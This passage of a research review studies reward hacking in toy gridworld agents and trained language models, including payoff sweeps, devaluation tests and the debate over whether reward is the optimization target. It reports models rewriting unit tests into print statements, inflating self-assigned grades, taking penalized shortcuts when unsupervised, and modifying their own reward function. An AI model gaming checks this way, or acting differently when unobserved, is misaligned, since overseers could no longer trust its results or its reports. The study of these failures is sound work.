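The 800-run payoff sweep outlined earlier would take one desktop computer ten days at Metoyer's pace. Training language models takes far more computation per run. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on programming problems. Each run lasted 200 steps with 256 answers per step, so it produced 51,200 programs, and 800 such runs would produce about 41 million.

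Researchers therefore use few seeds. Wu and Tang used five per model. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with eight seeds for their own method and three for each comparison method. If all three seeds at one payoff learn an exploit, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of runs that learn it still extends down to 29%.

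The best policy is also harder to know. A computer can calculate it exactly on a small grid, but not for a model that writes programs. Wu and Tang's models earn 0.5 points if their code compiles and another 3 if it passes every test. They can also rewrite the tests, which earns the same 3.5 points as a correct solution, so a perfect programmer would gain nothing by cheating. How much a real model would gain depends on how often it can solve the problems honestly, which can be estimated from control runs without access to the tests. The better of the two models, Phi-4-mini, solved 15.2% of the test problems after training in these runs, which would earn it about 0.96 points per honest attempt if all its code compiled.

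An exploit that a grader wrongly accepts usually earns the same reward as an honest success. To reward the exploit differently, the experimenter has to detect it in the model's output, whereas in a gridworld the experimenter can assign the reward to a tile. Wu and Tang could have penalized every rewritten test, since a program can detect one, but they kept the reward for exploits equal to the reward for honest successes.

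The fifth difference is what the agent has learned before reinforcement learning starts. A gridworld network starts with random weights, while a language model has already been trained on text about test files, games and maps.

### DeepMind's gridworlds in text

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao printed DeepMind's grids as text and had language models play them. The prompt includes the grid, the four moves, and a statement that the model is the letter A, but not the goal or the rewards. Four large models played 100 episodes of each grid with no training on the grids.

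In the absent supervisor grid, only the performance function applies the 30-point penalty for taking the short route while the supervisor is away. Dividing the gap between the two scores by 30 therefore gives the number of times per episode that the agent takes the short route unsupervised. The last three rows below show the calculated returns of three fixed policies.

| Player | Observed reward | Performance function | Unsupervised crossings per 100 episodes |
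|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.81 | 0.41 | 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.49 | 5.39 | 57 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.80 | 12.30 | 45 |
| Always the short route | 32 | 17 | 50 |
| Short route only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 | 50 |
| Always the long route | 41 | 41 | 0 |

The supervisor is absent in about half of the episodes, and GPT-5-mini took the short route in nearly all of those, where that route earns 6 points more than the long one. Çağatan and Zhao report that all four models also preferred the short route when the supervisor was watching, even though it then earns 24 points less.

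The models had no way of knowing the payoff, because the prompt didn't mention rewards and they received none while playing. They probably just walked to the square that looked like a goal, though Çağatan and Zhao call this specification gaming. Because the models were only missing information, their flat exploit rate over this range doesn't indicate a learning problem, as it would in a toy agent.

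Prior knowledge also affected the results in stranger ways. In the off-switch grid, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect score of 41.27 on the performance function. In its written reasoning, it mistook the letter I, which marks the interruption square, for an item to collect, an error that an agent can't make if it receives the grid as a matrix of arbitrary numbers. After the interruption, the model concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

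A language model also responds to instructions. In the boat race, Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9.06 on the performance function with the standard prompt and 21.96 when the prompt told it to complete laps, although the rewards were the same. Experiments that vary a language model's rewards therefore have to keep the prompt wording fixed as well.

### What training on the grids changed

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with groups of four attempts. The model writes a separate response for each move, so a 50-move episode can require 50 responses. The budget ran out before the largest model had converged on the absent supervisor grid and the boat race.

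Before training, models of all four sizes averaged an observed reward of −47 or lower on the absent supervisor grid. After training, two of the three training runs of the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 on observed reward and 10 on the performance function, each 7 points below the score of an agent that always takes the short route. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, reached about 40 and 25. An agent that always takes the short route can't average more than 32 on observed reward, so the largest model must often have taken the long route under supervision. Its scores are each 4 points below those of the policy with the highest observed reward, which takes the short route only when the supervisor is away.

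Çağatan and Zhao emphasize that the gap between the two scores persists at every size, and conclude that the models lock into the exploit before finding a safer policy. That describes the smaller models well, but the largest one seems to have learned to avoid the tile when crossing it loses reward and to cross it otherwise, as the payoffs favour. The evidence comes from approximate readings of unfinished training, so the result needs replicating.

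In the boat race, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters both learned to shuttle back and forth over one arrow tile, earning about 22 points of observed reward and almost nothing on the performance function. Çağatan and Zhao describe completing laps as the globally optimal policy, which is true for the performance function. But laps and shuttling both earn at most 25 points of observed reward in a 50-step episode, so the training signal did not favor laps.

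The models failed differently on the island grid, where the agent should walk to a goal without stepping into the water. Falling in ends the episode, and models up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. An agent that drowns after three steps loses only 3 points, while one that wanders for the whole episode loses 50, so drowning scores relatively well in a group where no attempt reaches the goal. Reaching the goal would have earned about 45 points. One seed of the largest model learned to reach it, but the other seeds did not do so reliably.

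The researchers tried several ways to make the models explore more. One prompt told the model to value unexplored areas and to question the obvious move. The model explored more at first, but after training on the absent supervisor grid it still took the same short route. It also made no difference when the researchers showed the model its last ten moves instead of two, or when they used GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that compares individual moves made from the same position.

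An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 left the exploits in place, and a weight of 0.1 made the models write nonsense. Leike and colleagues started their entropy weights in the same range, which worked for their agents because a random choice among four moves is still a legal move. In a language model, the bonus randomizes the words, and most alternatives to a sensible word make no sense. An experimenter can therefore do little to change the slope of a language model's response curve by making its policy more random.

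### Connecting a grade to the reward

Africa and Ting varied whether an exploit was rewarded. They trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on summarization, arithmetic and film-review sentiment, for 500 rounds on a single graphics processor. The model wrote an answer and then graded it from 0 to 1. In one condition, that grade was the reward. In another, which serves as the control, the reward came from an outside score of the answer, so the model could still give itself a high grade but earned no reward for doing so.

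The proof that inflating the grade is optimal assumes that the model can always inflate its grade and is never punished for it. A model that always gives itself a 1 then earns the maximum reward every time. If it instead does one honest task worth at most r, it loses at least 1 − r, because it can at best return to earning the maximum afterwards. A model that does the task less than perfectly therefore always has some incentive to inflate.

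The models' average grade for their own summaries exceeded the outside score by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it wasn't, so the models were overconfident even without an incentive. Some of the 0.37 difference between the two conditions probably came from worse summaries, since one model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored about 0.05 when it set its own reward and about 0.20 when an outside score did.

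Inflation was much smaller, at about 0.20, on the sentiment task, where honest work also earns more. Grades stop at 1, which is a simpler explanation for the smaller figure than a response to the payoff. A model that gets 80% of its answers right and always awards itself full marks has an inflation of exactly 0.20. The difference between tasks therefore can't show that a larger incentive produces more inflation.

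A sweep would need an adjustable incentive. The grader could check a random share q of the answers and deduct F points for an inflated grade. Giving a wrong answer full marks would then gain 1 − qF on average, so inflation would stop being worthwhile once qF exceeded 1. The experimenter could vary F from below 1/q to above it without changing the task.

### Making honest reward scarce

Wu and Tang instead changed how much reward the models could get by solving problems honestly. The models started rewriting the tests almost immediately, but the new tests contained real checks that the models' own solutions failed. After about ten steps, the models went back to solving problems. From about step 25 they rewrote the tests again, this time replacing the checks with statements that only print a message. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini exploited the tests on 99.9% of test problems and Llama-3.2-3B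 on 78.9%.

The reward for passing stayed fixed during these runs, but how often each approach succeeded changed. A model that rewrites a test and still fails it earns no more than one that fails the original, and a model that can't solve the problems loses little by trying again with easier tests. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding solutions and never returned to the exploit, while Llama-3.2-3B, which is weaker at programming, still did.

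To separate reward from difficulty, Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each training update. They tried caps of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 out of 256 answers. Lower caps brought the exploit back sooner in both models, which agrees with the break-even calculation. However, the cap also gave the models less practice at honest solutions, so it may have slowed their learning as well as weakening their incentive to solve problems honestly.

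The same paper includes an experiment that comes closer to a payoff sweep, although Wu and Tang designed it as a remedy. They measured how strongly each answer activated a pattern inside the model that they associate with taking shortcuts. If an answer scored above the average of its group, they multiplied its reward by

1 − α·σ(z)

where z is the number of standard deviations above the average, and σ is a function that rises from 0.5 towards 1 as z increases. With α = 1, a flagged answer keeps up to half its reward and never goes below zero. With α = 2, the multiplier is negative for every flagged answer. In Phi-4-mini, the exploit rate fell from 84.0% of test problems at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2, and larger values brought little further change.

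Exploitation therefore dropped between a setting where flagged exploits still earned some reward and one where they lost reward. A threshold at the break-even payoff would produce this drop, but the two settings are too far apart to show where a threshold lies. Answers are also flagged relative to their group, so if all 16 answers to a problem rewrite the tests, those below the group's average keep the full 3.5 points. This might be why a quarter of the exploitation survived.

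### Closing some exploits and leaving others open

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, changed the set of rewarded exploits partway through training. Their main model, with 14 billion parameters, wrote programs to pass an incomplete set of tests. It could exploit the tests by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, by ending the program early, or by adding a configuration file that interferes with the tests. By about step 180, about 40% of its answers passed these tests but failed nearly all the tests in a complete set.

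The researchers then made copies of the model and trained each with a different reward, without telling it about the change. In three copies, they closed two of the exploits and left one open. After 60 more steps, exploitation had shifted to the exploit that was still rewarded. It made up 85% to 91% of all exploits in each copy and appeared in 61%, 54% or 49% of answers, depending on which exploit was left open.

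The researchers rewarded another copy using the complete tests. Its exploit rate fell from 40% to 6% of answers within 20 steps and later to 3%. When they restored the incomplete tests after 80 steps, its exploit rate rose back above 25% within 22 steps. The original model had taken 164 steps to reach 25%.

Beigi and colleagues think the model kept its knowledge of the exploits, because it could still explain how an exploiting answer fooled the tests. Exposure may also have contributed, since a model that exploits in 3% of its answers produces plenty of examples for training to reinforce, whereas a new model may produce hardly any.

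### A very small language model

Neither the cap nor the closed exploits changed the reward for a successful exploit. Ward and colleagues built six environments in which that reward would be easy to change. They trained SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, about a thirtieth the size of Phi-4-mini. Training updates only 1.7 million added parameters and takes 500 to 2,000 steps. They ran three seeds per method.

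The tasks include adding three-digit numbers, sorting a list and naming the colour of a banana. Each has a task reward and a separate exploit reward. In three environments, the model earns an extra 0.1 points for each different word it uses from a list of four, such as "actually", up to 0.3 points. A program can detect these words without error, so the model earns the exploit reward only when it uses them, just as an agent in a grid environment earns it only by reaching a particular tile. Half of the prompts give no exploit reward and serve as a control.

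Ward and colleagues also measured how often the untrained model used each exploit. The rates ranged from 0.3% of answers for repeating a phrase to 14.7% for adding needless words to a sum. Even the rarest exploit would appear once or twice in a batch of 512 answers, so if the model failed to learn it, the reason would probably not be that the exploit never came up in training.

In the banana task, using the exploit doesn't lower the task reward. "A banana is actually yellow" earns 1.1 points and the plain answer earns 1, so any positive bonus favours the exploit. Sorting is more useful for a payoff sweep because its exploit, copying the list without sorting it, does lower the task reward. If one number in a list of eight is already in the right place, copying the list earns 1/8 from the task and 7/8 from the exploit reward, for a total of 1, the same as sorting it correctly. The reward definitions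 produce this tie for every list that isn't already sorted, so the exploit reward the researchers chose is exactly the break-even payoff.

An experimenter could multiply that reward by k and test values of k above and below 1. A model that sorts imperfectly would have a lower break-even point. At k = 0.5, copying the list of eight earns 0.56 points, more than a model would earn by sorting honestly and putting only half the numbers in the right places.

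Ward and colleagues use GRPO with groups of 32 answers, and its normalization can cancel out the size of the exploit bonus. If all 32 answers name the banana's colour correctly and one earns the bonus by adding "actually", that answer's advantage is about 5.5 whether the bonus is 0.01 or 1. If only half the answers are correct, a bonus of 0.1 adds just 0.2 to the advantage. The push towards the exploit would therefore grow as the model mastered the task, so a sweep of bonus sizes also needs runs that subtract the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

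Training also penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In an idealized version, where the penalty has weight β and applies to the whole answer, the best policy satisfies

odds of exploiting = starting odds × exp(b/β)

where b is the extra reward for exploiting. With β = 0.05, an exploit that starts at 14.7% of answers reaches 50% at a bonus of 0.09. One that starts at 0.3% needs a bonus of 0.29. Ward and colleagues normalize the rewards and average the penalty over the words of an answer, so these figures don't predict their results. They do illustrate how prior knowledge can move the response curve even when the model has found the exploit and trained for as long as it needs.

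Ward and colleagues built these environments to test a way of removing unwanted behaviour, so they tuned the environments until ordinary training produced a high exploit rate. They therefore report how models behave where exploitation reliably develops, but not how that behaviour changes across a range of exploit rewards.

### Which toy findings have a counterpart

Language models exploit more when exploits are rewarded, as agents in small environments do. When Beigi and colleagues rewarded only real solutions, exploitation fell to 3% of answers, much as tampering fell when REALab's agents received a secure reward. Lowering the honest return also increased exploitation in Wu and Tang's experiment, as expected. The island grid reproduces Metoyer's less obvious result that a learner can settle on behaviour that earns less than doing the task.

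The text gridworlds may also show a similar effect of ability. The largest Qwen2.5 model seems to have stopped taking the short route only where that route loses reward, as a more capable agent should.

The break-even payoff remains largely untested in these experiments. Most either rewarded an exploit or did not, or changed the supply of honest reward. The rubric-graded runs described earlier varied the size of a bonus, but every value rewarded the shortcut. They could show that a larger bonus makes exploitation start earlier, but not how large the bonus must be for exploitation to begin. Wu and Tang's penalty took the exploit from reward to loss in a single step. None of these results show whether exploitation rises suddenly or gradually as the payoff passes break-even.

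Africa and Ting used REINFORCE, and the other language-model studies used GRPO or a close variant. These are all policy-gradient methods, so the studies can't test the prediction that Q-learning and Sarsa have different break-even payoffs. They also don't vary how many times a model can collect the same reward, the factor that made the response curve so steep on the loop grid.

Unlike the toy sweeps, the language-model work follows a model that had already learned to exploit. Metoyer trained new agents at every penalty level, so those results can't show whether the penalty that prevents agents from learning to tamper would also stop agents that already do. Exploitation returned quickly in Beigi and colleagues' model, which suggests that the two penalties could differ. Testing this on a grid would take two sets of runs, one raising the penalty during training and one lowering it.

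## What a response to payoff says about the agent

When an exploit's payoff falls, an agent may stop using the exploit because further training changed its policy, or because it took the new payoff into account when choosing its actions. A payoff sweep doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it trains new agents at every payoff. To separate them, the experimenter has to change the payoff after training has ended.

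### Four explanations of one failure

An agent on the loop grid might move back and forth over the tile until time runs out, never reaching the goal. This could be a malfunction, such as a faulty sensor that makes the agent return to the tile regardless of the tile's reward.

The agent may also be acting out of habit. Stepping back onto the tile brought reward during training, which made the agent more likely to repeat that move from the same square. If it is a habit, the agent now makes the move whenever it is on that square, without predicting what will follow.

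Another possibility is incomplete learning, in which training stops or gets stuck before it reaches the best policy. The MiniGrid agents that responded to how much they had to give up to tamper, but did not behave optimally, are an example.

The last explanation is that the agent pursues reward. It represents reward in some form, predicts how much each course of action will bring, and takes the one that brings the most.

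| Explanation | Exploit rate as the payoff in training rises | Behaviour when the payoff changes after training |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Flat | No change |
| Habit | Rises, close to break-even after enough training | No change |
| Incomplete learning | Usually rises, but possibly far from break-even | No change, or an erratic one if the agent has only partly learned to use information about the payoff |
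| Pursuit of reward | Rises at break-even | Changes at once, if the agent can tell that the payoff is different |

Incomplete learning overlaps with the other explanations because it describes how good a policy is, not how the agent picks its actions. For example, an agent stuck in a bad habit has also learned incompletely. To detect incomplete learning, the experimenter can compare the agent's return with the best policy's and train for longer. Longer training should reduce exploitation when the payoff is below break-even, unless the agent is stuck.

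All of these explanations except malfunction can produce a rising curve. Consider three simple agents on the loop grid with the closing door, where looping for a whole 100-step episode returns 50b − 100 and walking to the goal returns 40:

- The habit agent stores two numbers, the average returns that looping and going to the goal brought in training, and takes the option with the higher number. It loops in every run with b above 2.8 and in none below.
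- The pursuing agent knows the layout and the current payoff, calculates both returns before it moves, and takes the better option. It also loops in every run with b above 2.8 and in none below.
- The half-trained agent works like the habit agent, but its two numbers still contain random errors, so the share of runs that loop rises gradually around b = 2.8.

The habit agent and the pursuing agent have identical response curves, so testing more seeds or payoffs could not tell them apart. They would behave differently if the experimenter trained both at b = 4, froze them, and then lowered the tile's reward to 0. The habit agent would still have stored values of 100 for looping and 40 for the goal, so it would loop and get −100. The pursuing agent would calculate −100 for looping and walk to the goal.

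### Lowering the value of an outcome

Animal psychologists developed this kind of test for rats. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. The rats also received a second food that didn't depend on pressing. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the food it had pressed for and a control group an aversion to the other food. When the rats next had access to the lever, pressing it produced no food. In both of the paper's experiments, the rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the control rats.

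The control group rules out the simpler explanation that acquiring any food aversion makes a rat press less. In later tests, Adams and Dickinson confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

Withholding the food is essential because a rat that pressed the lever, got the food and disliked it would learn to press less even if its pressing were pure habit. Without the food, to press less, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing leads to this food and that this food is now unpleasant.

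*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains the test using two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-free method stores one number for each action, its expected long-run reward. That number doesn't record which food the reward came from, so it stays the same when the food loses its value. A model-based method learns what each action leads to and works out the consequences when it has to choose, so a change in the food's value affects the choice immediately.

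Rats show both patterns. Lowering the food's value reduces lever pressing after moderate training but not after extensive training. Even extensively trained rats still respond to the lower value if they can perform two actions for two different foods. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain relies on whichever method gives the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. In their simulations, the model-based estimates were more certain early in training because that method made better use of limited experience. The stored values for the lever press, which comes a step before the reward, became more certain later because they avoid the errors of a longer calculation.

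The test also agrees with other measures of planning. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* reports two experiments in which people who showed more model-based learning during training were more sensitive to an outcome later losing its value.

A2C, PPO, DQN and Q-learning are all model-free methods. Testing how they respond to a changed payoff is worthwhile only if the agent can find out the new payoff, since a frozen policy can't otherwise change its behaviour.

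### A gridworld that displays the payoff

On the loop grid, the matrix that the agent observes could include one extra cell for the current value of b and another for the episode length, H. The payoff should vary between training episodes, and the display should always be accurate, so that the agent has a reason to use it. If b never varied in training, the display would always show the same number, and we could learn very little from the agent's reaction to a new one.

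After training, the experimenter freezes the network, displays a payoff and records whether the agent heads first for the tile or the goal. Freezing replaces the extinction procedure used with rats, whose learning can't be switched off. A frozen network that has a memory and receives its reward as an input could still adjust within an episode, so the experimenter also has to hide the reward during the test.

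DeepMind's absent supervisor grid, from Leike and colleagues, already shows the agent whether the supervisor is there to penalize the short route. An agent that has learned to take this route only when unsupervised will switch routes as soon as the supervisor appears, without further training. But the agent practised both cases in training, so switching requires only two habits, one for each case.

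The payoff display has the same weakness. An agent trained at many payoffs in 100-step episodes could learn the rule "loop if the number is above 2.8". Networks often generalize well between the values they were trained on, so the rule could also work at payoffs the agent had never seen. The agent would then appear to pursue reward even though it was only following a habit triggered by the displayed number.

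Neuroscientists have run into this problem with the two-step task, in which a subject's first choice usually leads to one of two states, where it may find a reward. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed in simulations that model-free strategies can look like model-based ones under certain conditions. For example, a subject can learn which first choice to make when rewards have recently come from a particular state, without planning ahead. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version that occasionally reverses which choice usually leads to which state, so that the learned rule stops working but planning is still possible.

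Changing the episode length has a similar effect on the loop grid, because the break-even payoff is 2.8 in a 100-step episode and 6 in a 20-step one. During training, the agent could have access to the tile only in 100-step episodes. It would learn what the displayed length means from other episodes, in which a wall blocks the tile and the agent chooses between a near goal and a more valuable one that it can reach only if the episode is long enough. In the test, the agent would have access to the tile in a short episode for the first time.

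| Display in the test | Return from looping | Return from the goal | Fixed looping habit | Rule "loop above 2.8" | Pursuit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 4, H = 100 | 100 | 40 | Loops | Loops | Loops |
| b = 1, H = 100 | −50 | 40 | Loops | Goal | Goal |
| b = 4, H = 20 | 20 | 40 | Loops | Loops | Goal |
| b = 8, H = 20 | 60 | 40 | Loops | Loops | Loops |

The third row distinguishes the learned rule from pursuit. The fourth tests whether the agent has only learned to head for the nearest goal whenever the episode is short, a habit that would give the right answer in the third row but the wrong one in the fourth.

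An experimenter can keep adding combinations, each of which rules out another shortcut. A network that gets all of them right must be doing something close to calculating the returns. Its choices alone can't show whether it represents reward as such, because that depends on its internal workings.

The change in payoff also has to be large enough. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. Lowering the tile's reward from 4 to 3 in a 100-step episode would have this effect. Looping would still return 50 against the goal's 40, so even an agent that pursued reward perfectly would keep looping. A simulation in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* makes a much larger change, lowering a food reward from 1 to −1.

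Two controls would help show that the test works. An exact planner that reads the display should give the right answer in every row. A tabular Q-learning agent that trains at b = 4 and can't see the display should loop in every row.

### Whether trained agents pursue reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning probably won't produce agents whose main aim is reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The essay deals with policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE.

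These methods use reward to change the network so that it takes certain actions more often in certain situations. Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. This strengthens whatever leads the robot to recognize trash, pick it up and drop it in the can. If the robot later learns that the button produces reward, that knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened any tendency to act for the button's sake.

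Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward. He also points out that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes without making that their main aim. On the loop grid, if the tile always gives the same positive reward, training favours an agent that seeks the tile as much as one that seeks reward.

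In comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano replies that, in practice, the actions that earn the most reward are not always the ones that complete the task. An agent that understands the world well will therefore earn more by choosing actions for their expected reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour such agents over time. Lukas Finnveden adds that even small differences in reward could be enough to produce this effect if they are always present. For example, a system trained on human ratings could almost always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will reward.

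Steve Byrnes responds that a small advantage might not decide the outcome. Other pressures in training, such as regularization, could favour a policy that earns slightly less. An agent that already has a different aim and understands how training works might also avoid trying actions that would change that aim.

Christiano's reply seems strongest when training is varied, and the grid with a display could test this. One group of agents would train at a single payoff and another at many, and both would then face the unfamiliar combinations in the table. If varied training produces pursuit, the group trained at many payoffs should do better in the 20-step episodes. More general habits could also explain a better score, but if that group did no better, the result would count against the reply, at least for networks of that size.

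Whether an agent pursues reward also depends on its algorithm. Planners like the exact ones in Camera Dropbox pursue reward by construction, because they predict rewards and search for the actions with the highest total. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), the writer Gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) accepts a narrower version of Turner's claim but points out that researchers aim to build systems that maximize reward.

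Turner (2025) withdraws part of his earlier case in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He had argued that agents would acquire other aims before they learned anything about reward, but language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce reward-focused reasoning from the start. He still doesn't expect training to turn a model into a reward optimizer spontaneously. He cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This result fits his prediction, but another possible explanation is that the model rarely considered the option.

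The follow-up distinguishes reward optimization from specification gaming, which means finding an unintended way to score well on a task. An agent that moves back and forth over a tile is gaming the specification, so even a steep response curve is not evidence against Turner's essay.

Some commenters on the follow-up doubt that the distinction matters much in practice, because the two kinds of agent would differ mainly in the rare situations where they could overwrite the reward itself. One commenter describes a model that was supposed to make a function run faster but overwrote the timer instead. This counts as reward tampering by the definitions used here, since the model changed an input to the reward process. But the model could have done so only to make the function appear fast, without representing reward at all.

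*Physics of RL* (2026) gives a mathematical account of when pursuit should develop. On each attempt at a task, a model either reasons about how to get reward or relies on ordinary skill. Both approaches improve with use, and training shifts towards the more successful one. On a single task, reasoning about reward wins if it starts ahead and ordinary skill doesn't quickly catch up, or if it improves much faster. Training on many different tasks can favour it further, because what the model learns about seeking reward on one task carries over to others. The less often a model reasons about reward at the start of training, the more varied its tasks have to be for such reasoning to take over.

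The model assumes that getting better at one approach doesn't help with the other, which its author calls probably unrealistic, and its predictions still need testing in real training runs. If it is roughly right, a single small grid is one of the least likely places for an agent to learn to pursue reward. Even if every agent on the loop grid turned out to act from habit, that would be little evidence about a language model trained on thousands of tasks. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) adds that the learned solution can depend on which strategies are tried first in training, so the reward alone doesn't determine how a trained model reasons.

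### Objections to toy evidence

Agents also find exploits that nobody planted, which is a reply to the common objection that it is no surprise when they find one the designer put there. The boat race copies a flaw that researchers found in the video game *CoastRunners*. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, covering the work of more than 100 researchers. It mostly excludes staged demonstrations and concentrates on behaviour that appeared while researchers were working on something else.

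These anecdotes show that unplanned exploits happen, but not how often, because Dharna and colleagues chose them for being surprising. Planted exploits can't show how often either, so the objection is fair against anyone who uses a toy exploit rate to estimate how common exploits are in real systems. But planting an exploit lets the experimenter set its payoff and measure how a learner responds to it.

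Another objection is that toy agents have no concept of what the designer intended. Leike and colleagues make this point about the tomato grid, where the agent can't know whether standing in the bucket's square only changes what it sees or is an ingenious solution, like turning on a sprinkler that waters every plant. They answer that designers of real systems will also write faulty rewards, and that some algorithms can find the right behaviour anyway. For example, an agent that learns about a state's reward from several other states can detect and discard corrupted readings.

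A toy agent's response to exploit rewards is a good reason to test algorithms on misspecified rewards, but not to call the agent's exploit disobedience or deceit. Many language models can understand an instruction and exploit the reward anyway, so the same exploit rate may need a different explanation in a language model than in a toy agent.

Toy agents also can't reason about being trained. When Leike and colleagues designed the absent supervisor grid, they were thinking of capable systems that might behave well in tests and differently in deployment, as some diesel cars did in emissions tests. A toy agent can produce this pattern in the grid by learning two habits, one for when the supervisor is present and one for when it is absent. Unlike any toy agent, a system that understood training could avoid an exploit while researchers are watching because it expects them to remove it. Its response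 curve during training could be flat or even fall as the payoff rises, although it would exploit later, so a toy agent's curve can't be used to predict how such a system would behave.

Toy agents also have limited ability to transfer an exploit to new settings. A network trained on one grid learns that grid's objects and layout, and moving the edge of the lava by one cell was enough to confuse DeepMind's agents. Training on many layouts with different exploits, and testing on new ones, would partly address this. But an agent that had learned to look for repeatable tiles still couldn't apply the idea to a programming task, whereas a language model might.

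Leike and colleagues defend gridworlds as minimal safety checks. They claim only that failing on a grid is a bad sign, not that passing proves an algorithm safe, so their defence survives these objections. A simple calculation shows how much more informative a failure is than a pass.

Suppose half of the algorithms under test have a serious flaw. Flawed algorithms fail on the grid 60% of the time, and sound ones fail by chance 5% of the time. A failure then raises the probability of a flaw from 50% to 92%, while a pass lowers it to 30%. If flawed algorithms fail only 20% of the time, a failure still raises the probability to 80%, but a pass lowers it only to 46%. These invented numbers show that a failure can remain informative even when the toy environment captures few of the problems that matter.

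This holds only if sound algorithms rarely fail the test. The text-gridworld models that ignored a penalty had no information about it, so a sound system could have failed too. If sound algorithms failed half the time, and the grid exposed 60% of flaws, a failure would raise the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 55%. Before treating a failure as evidence of a flaw, an experimenter should therefore check that the agent had the information it needed to succeed.

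An agent may pass a test only because it can't do much. Leike and colleagues partly guard against this by counting task completion in the performance function, so an agent that does nothing can score lower than one that does the job unsafely. They also warn that each performance function is specific to its environment and may not apply to other examples of the same problem. A researcher who adjusts an algorithm until it passes may therefore have fitted it to one grid without fixing the flaw, so it makes sense to reserve some grids for the final test.
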